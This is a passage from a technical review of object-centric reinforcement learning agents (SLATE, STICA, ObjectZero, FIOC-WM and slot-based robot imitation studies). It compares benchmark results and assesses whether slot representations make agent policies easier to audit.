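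The benefit of slots depended on the task. Most agents learned to reach the blue square more than 80% of the time. When they had to push it, an ordinary convolutional network did about as well as the best slot extractor, SLATE, and the other slot extractors failed. Slots had a large advantage only when the agent had to compare objects. SLATE then succeeded 98% of the time, about as often as an agent that received the true object list, while agents using grids or single vectors failed.

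Slots were not enough by themselves. SLATE's 98% came from a policy with self-attention between the slots. When Yoon and colleagues replaced this with an ordinary network, success on the two comparison tasks fell to 24% and 23%. The agent given the true object list did badly with new colours, because the list stored each object's type as an arbitrary number. Its success rate on the comparison tasks fell from almost 100% to 30% or less when new colours appeared. Agents using slots generally did better, perhaps because learned vectors represent a new colour as similar to familiar ones.

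More recent agents also learn a world model and train on the outcomes it predicts. DreamerV3, a common baseline, does this with a single representation of the whole scene. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* presents STICA, which predicts each slot separately and learns its slots from scratch during training. STICA's main test used eight Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot sees a 3D scene from its own viewpoint and has to reach a goal area or press the correct button. The table shows the published scores averaged by task type.

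| Tasks | DreamerV3 | STICA |
|---|---|---|
| Four goal tasks | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Four button tasks | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| All eight | 10.2 | 12.4 |

STICA's whole lead comes from the button tasks, where the robot must pick one green button among several yellow ones. In the simplest goal task, DreamerV3 scored 19.1 and STICA 13.6. Each result averages only three training runs. The scores also leave out the penalties for hitting obstacles, which Safety Gym was built to measure, so they don't show which agent is safer.

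### What STICA's causal attention computes

STICA's policy is a Transformer that receives the slots and one extra token, whose output determines the action. For each slot k, a small network estimates a "causality score" p_k between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the slot matters to the task. The policy computes ordinary attention weights, multiplies each by a factor and rescales them to add up to 1. The published matrix formula reduces to these factors:

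from slot j to the action token: p_j

from slot j to slot i: p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

Suppose the action token gives the coin a weight of 0.5, the door 0.3 and itself 0.2. The coin's weight is multiplied by its score of 0.1, the door's by its score of 0.9, and the token's weight on itself by 1. This gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.20, which rescale to 0.10, 0.52 and 0.38. The door now has the largest weight instead of the coin.

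As with COMET's slot scores, a low score doesn't prevent the coin from affecting the decision. The factor from coin to door is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so information about the coin can still reach the action token through the door in a later layer of the ten-layer policy. Even with a coin score of 0, the factor would be 0.1. It reaches zero only if the coin scores exactly 0 and the door exactly 1.

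The paper notes that "causality" here means dependency between tokens, not the result of a causal experiment. Removing the mechanism lowered performance substantially in the two tasks tested, so it helps the agent learn. The paper also shows attention maps in which the value network (which estimates the return) attends only to the target, while the policy network gives some attention to other objects. But it doesn't report changing an object or its score to see whether the action changes. An auditor could test whether the scores explain the agent's actions by replacing the lowest-scoring slot and then the highest-scoring one, measuring D each time.

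### Search and interaction graphs

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) introduces ObjectZero, an agent that combines slots with planning. A graph network predicts how the slots will change after each candidate action, and a tree search follows the most promising actions several steps ahead, gradually dropping the weaker ones. ObjectZero builds on EfficientZeroV2, which does the same kind of search without dividing the scene into slots, so the comparison between the two is unusually direct.

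ObjectZero and DreamerV3 performed about equally well on both tasks tested, touching a target with a robot finger and lifting a block with a robot arm. ObjectZero learned the first task faster and did slightly better on the second. The results are learning curves from three training runs, with no table of scores. They suggest that object structure neither hurt nor helped performance much here, compared with a strong flat agent.

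ObjectZero's graph connects every slot to every other, so the computation needed for relations grows roughly with the square of the number of slots. Five slots have 20 directed connections, and 50 slots have 2,450. Vakhitov and colleagues also consider it a major barrier to using the agent in arbitrary real environments that objects are difficult to separate in realistic scenes.

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Lippe and Magliacane, 2025) presents FIOC-WM, a method that learns which objects affect each other at each moment. A high-level policy chooses each interaction in turn, such as arm with kettle and then kettle with stove, and a low-level policy carries it out. FIOC-WM had the highest average success rate on five of eight single tasks in simulated kitchens, homes and tabletop scenes. On one tabletop task, it succeeded 81% of the time,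 compared with 65% for DreamerV3.

Its advantage was larger when Feng and colleagues tested the agents in scenes with more than the three objects used in training.

| Objects | FIOC-WM | EIT | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| 6 | 81% | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| 8 | 70% | 62% | 53% | 44% |

EIT is also object-centric but has no world model, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 use representations that aren't divided into objects. Both object-centric agents perform slightly worse at first but then hold up much better, which is good evidence that representing objects separately helps with this kind of change.

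The single-task comparison with DreamerV3 is less fair than it looks. Except in the simplest environment, FIOC-WM learned its world model from 2,000 episodes played by trained DreamerV3 agents. When Feng and colleagues used random actions instead, success on the tabletop task fell from 81% to 64%, about the same as DreamerV3. Removing the high-level policy lowered success to 58%. Much of the gain therefore comes from good training data and dividing the task into stages.

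The interaction graph is the most interesting part for an auditor, because Feng and colleagues compared it with the true interactions in a simple 2D world. With nine objects, their best method had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for a method that inferred interactions from attention weights. A perfect graph would have an error of 0. But this comparison only measures how well the model identifies which objects affect each other, not whether the policy uses that information.

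### Robots that learn by imitation

Several robot studies from 2026 more directly compare slots with ordinary image features. They use imitation learning, so their results may not apply to agents that learn by trial and error.

In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a red cube and move it to a target position. They kept the policy the same and changed only the frozen image encoder. With seven slots for each of two cameras, the arm succeeded in 55.0% of trials. With one global feature per camera it succeeded in 32.6%, and with a 4 × 4 grid of features in 31.7%, so dividing the image into more pieces was not enough to help.

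The slot policy's 55.0% success rate depends on information a robot would not normally have. The simulator gave every policy the target's true position, projected onto the camera images. Without it, the rate fell to 31.0%. The published margins of error come from repeated tests of one selected policy per encoder, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, the slot policy succeeded only 5.3% of the time. The arm hid the cube from one camera as it approached, and the extractor had no memory of earlier frames. Li, Chapin and colleagues diagnosed the failures with a short program that sorts them by the arm's movements, for example into "never grasped the cube" and "came close to the target but missed". In 72% of stacking attempts, the arm never grasped the cube. The program doesn't use the policy or the images, so it would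 work just as well on a flat network. The paper doesn't report the other encoders' stacking results, so it isn't clear whether slots caused the failures.

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) ran broader tests on two simulated benchmarks and a real robot arm. Under normal conditions, slots matched or beat the best dense features, which describe the image as a grid. They then changed the scenes. The table shows success rates for two dense encoders, DINOv2 and Theia, and two slot encoders built on DINOv2. One slot encoder was trained on everyday photographs and the other on robot videos.

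| Change | DINOv2 | Theia | Slots (photographs) | Slots (robot videos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, extra objects | 39% | 65% | 21% | 46% |
| Simulation, new textures | 27% | 28% | 48% | 36% |
| Simulation, new lighting | 52% | 48% | 71% | 65% |
| Real arm, extra objects | 6% | 6% | 27% | 37% |
| Real arm, new textures | 8% | 8% | 29% | 44% |

Slots clearly help with changes of texture and lighting, but in simulation they do worse than Theia when extra objects appear. Chapin and colleagues looked at the slots' masks and found that features of the extra objects had merged into the slots for the gripper and the target.

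Using 20 slots instead of 10 raised success with extra objects to 60% but lowered success in normal scenes from 76% to about 61%, probably because the spare slots split objects into parts.

These studies suggest that dividing a scene into objects need not reduce performance and can improve it. But the researchers chose slots to make the robots more reliable, not to make the policies readable. The slots are unnamed vectors that go into a Transformer, so the studies provide little evidence about how readable concepts or rules would affect performance. *STORM* (2026) goes a little further towards readability by using nouns from the robot's instructions to guide the slots, which could tell an auditor what a slot is supposed to contain.

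### One format for many games

A convolutional network can play any Atari game from the same kind of image, whereas an object list has a different length and different attributes in each game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* proposes object masking as a compromise. Masking keeps the parts of the screen that contain objects, blacks out the rest and gives the result to an ordinary convolutional network. A stricter version replaces each object with a plain rectangle, which hides its colour and texture. Agents trained on masked images generally matched or outperformed ordinary pixel agents, and coped better with visual changes.

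The format is general because it discards most of the structure. In the coin grid, masking would leave three coloured cells on a black background, and the policy would still be a flat network receiving 300 numbers. The auditor could rule out the colour of the empty cells as a cue, but would have no separate vector for the coin and no named distance to the door.

### Choosing the concepts

Much of the guided SCoBots' design is specific to each game, because Delfosse and colleagues gave every game its own list of concepts. The list for Tennis includes a concept that predicts where the ball will land, the list for Skiing includes the skier's orientation, and the list for Freeway covers only the four nearest objects. Someone who knows a game can make these choices in an afternoon. In an unfamiliar environment, they may leave out a concept and limit the agent's performance, or keep too many and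 make its decisions harder to read.

Some tasks don't divide neatly into objects. A robot folding a towel has to respond to creases that appear and vanish, and a robot pouring water can't treat each drop as an entity. A designer could still define useful quantities, such as the water level in the glass, but these describe the whole scene rather than relations between objects. Slots would still group the pixels, but the groups might not match anything the task depends on.

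The most widely used general-purpose agents of late 2026 are even further from these test beds. They are built on large language models and can read documents, write programs and run commands on a computer. The learned extractors in this section mostly used between five and 20 slots, while a software project can contain thousands of files and functions. Some relations in a project are easy to define, such as one function calling another. But an agent also has to interpret what a user meant by a request, and no short list of named quantities could contain everything it needs to write the next line of code. A bottleneck strict enough to be readable would probably prevent the agent from doing its job, and a looser one would leave room for leakage.

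Interventions transfer to other systems much more easily than relational and object-centric architectures do. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' renaming test on a language model required no object list and no change to the model.
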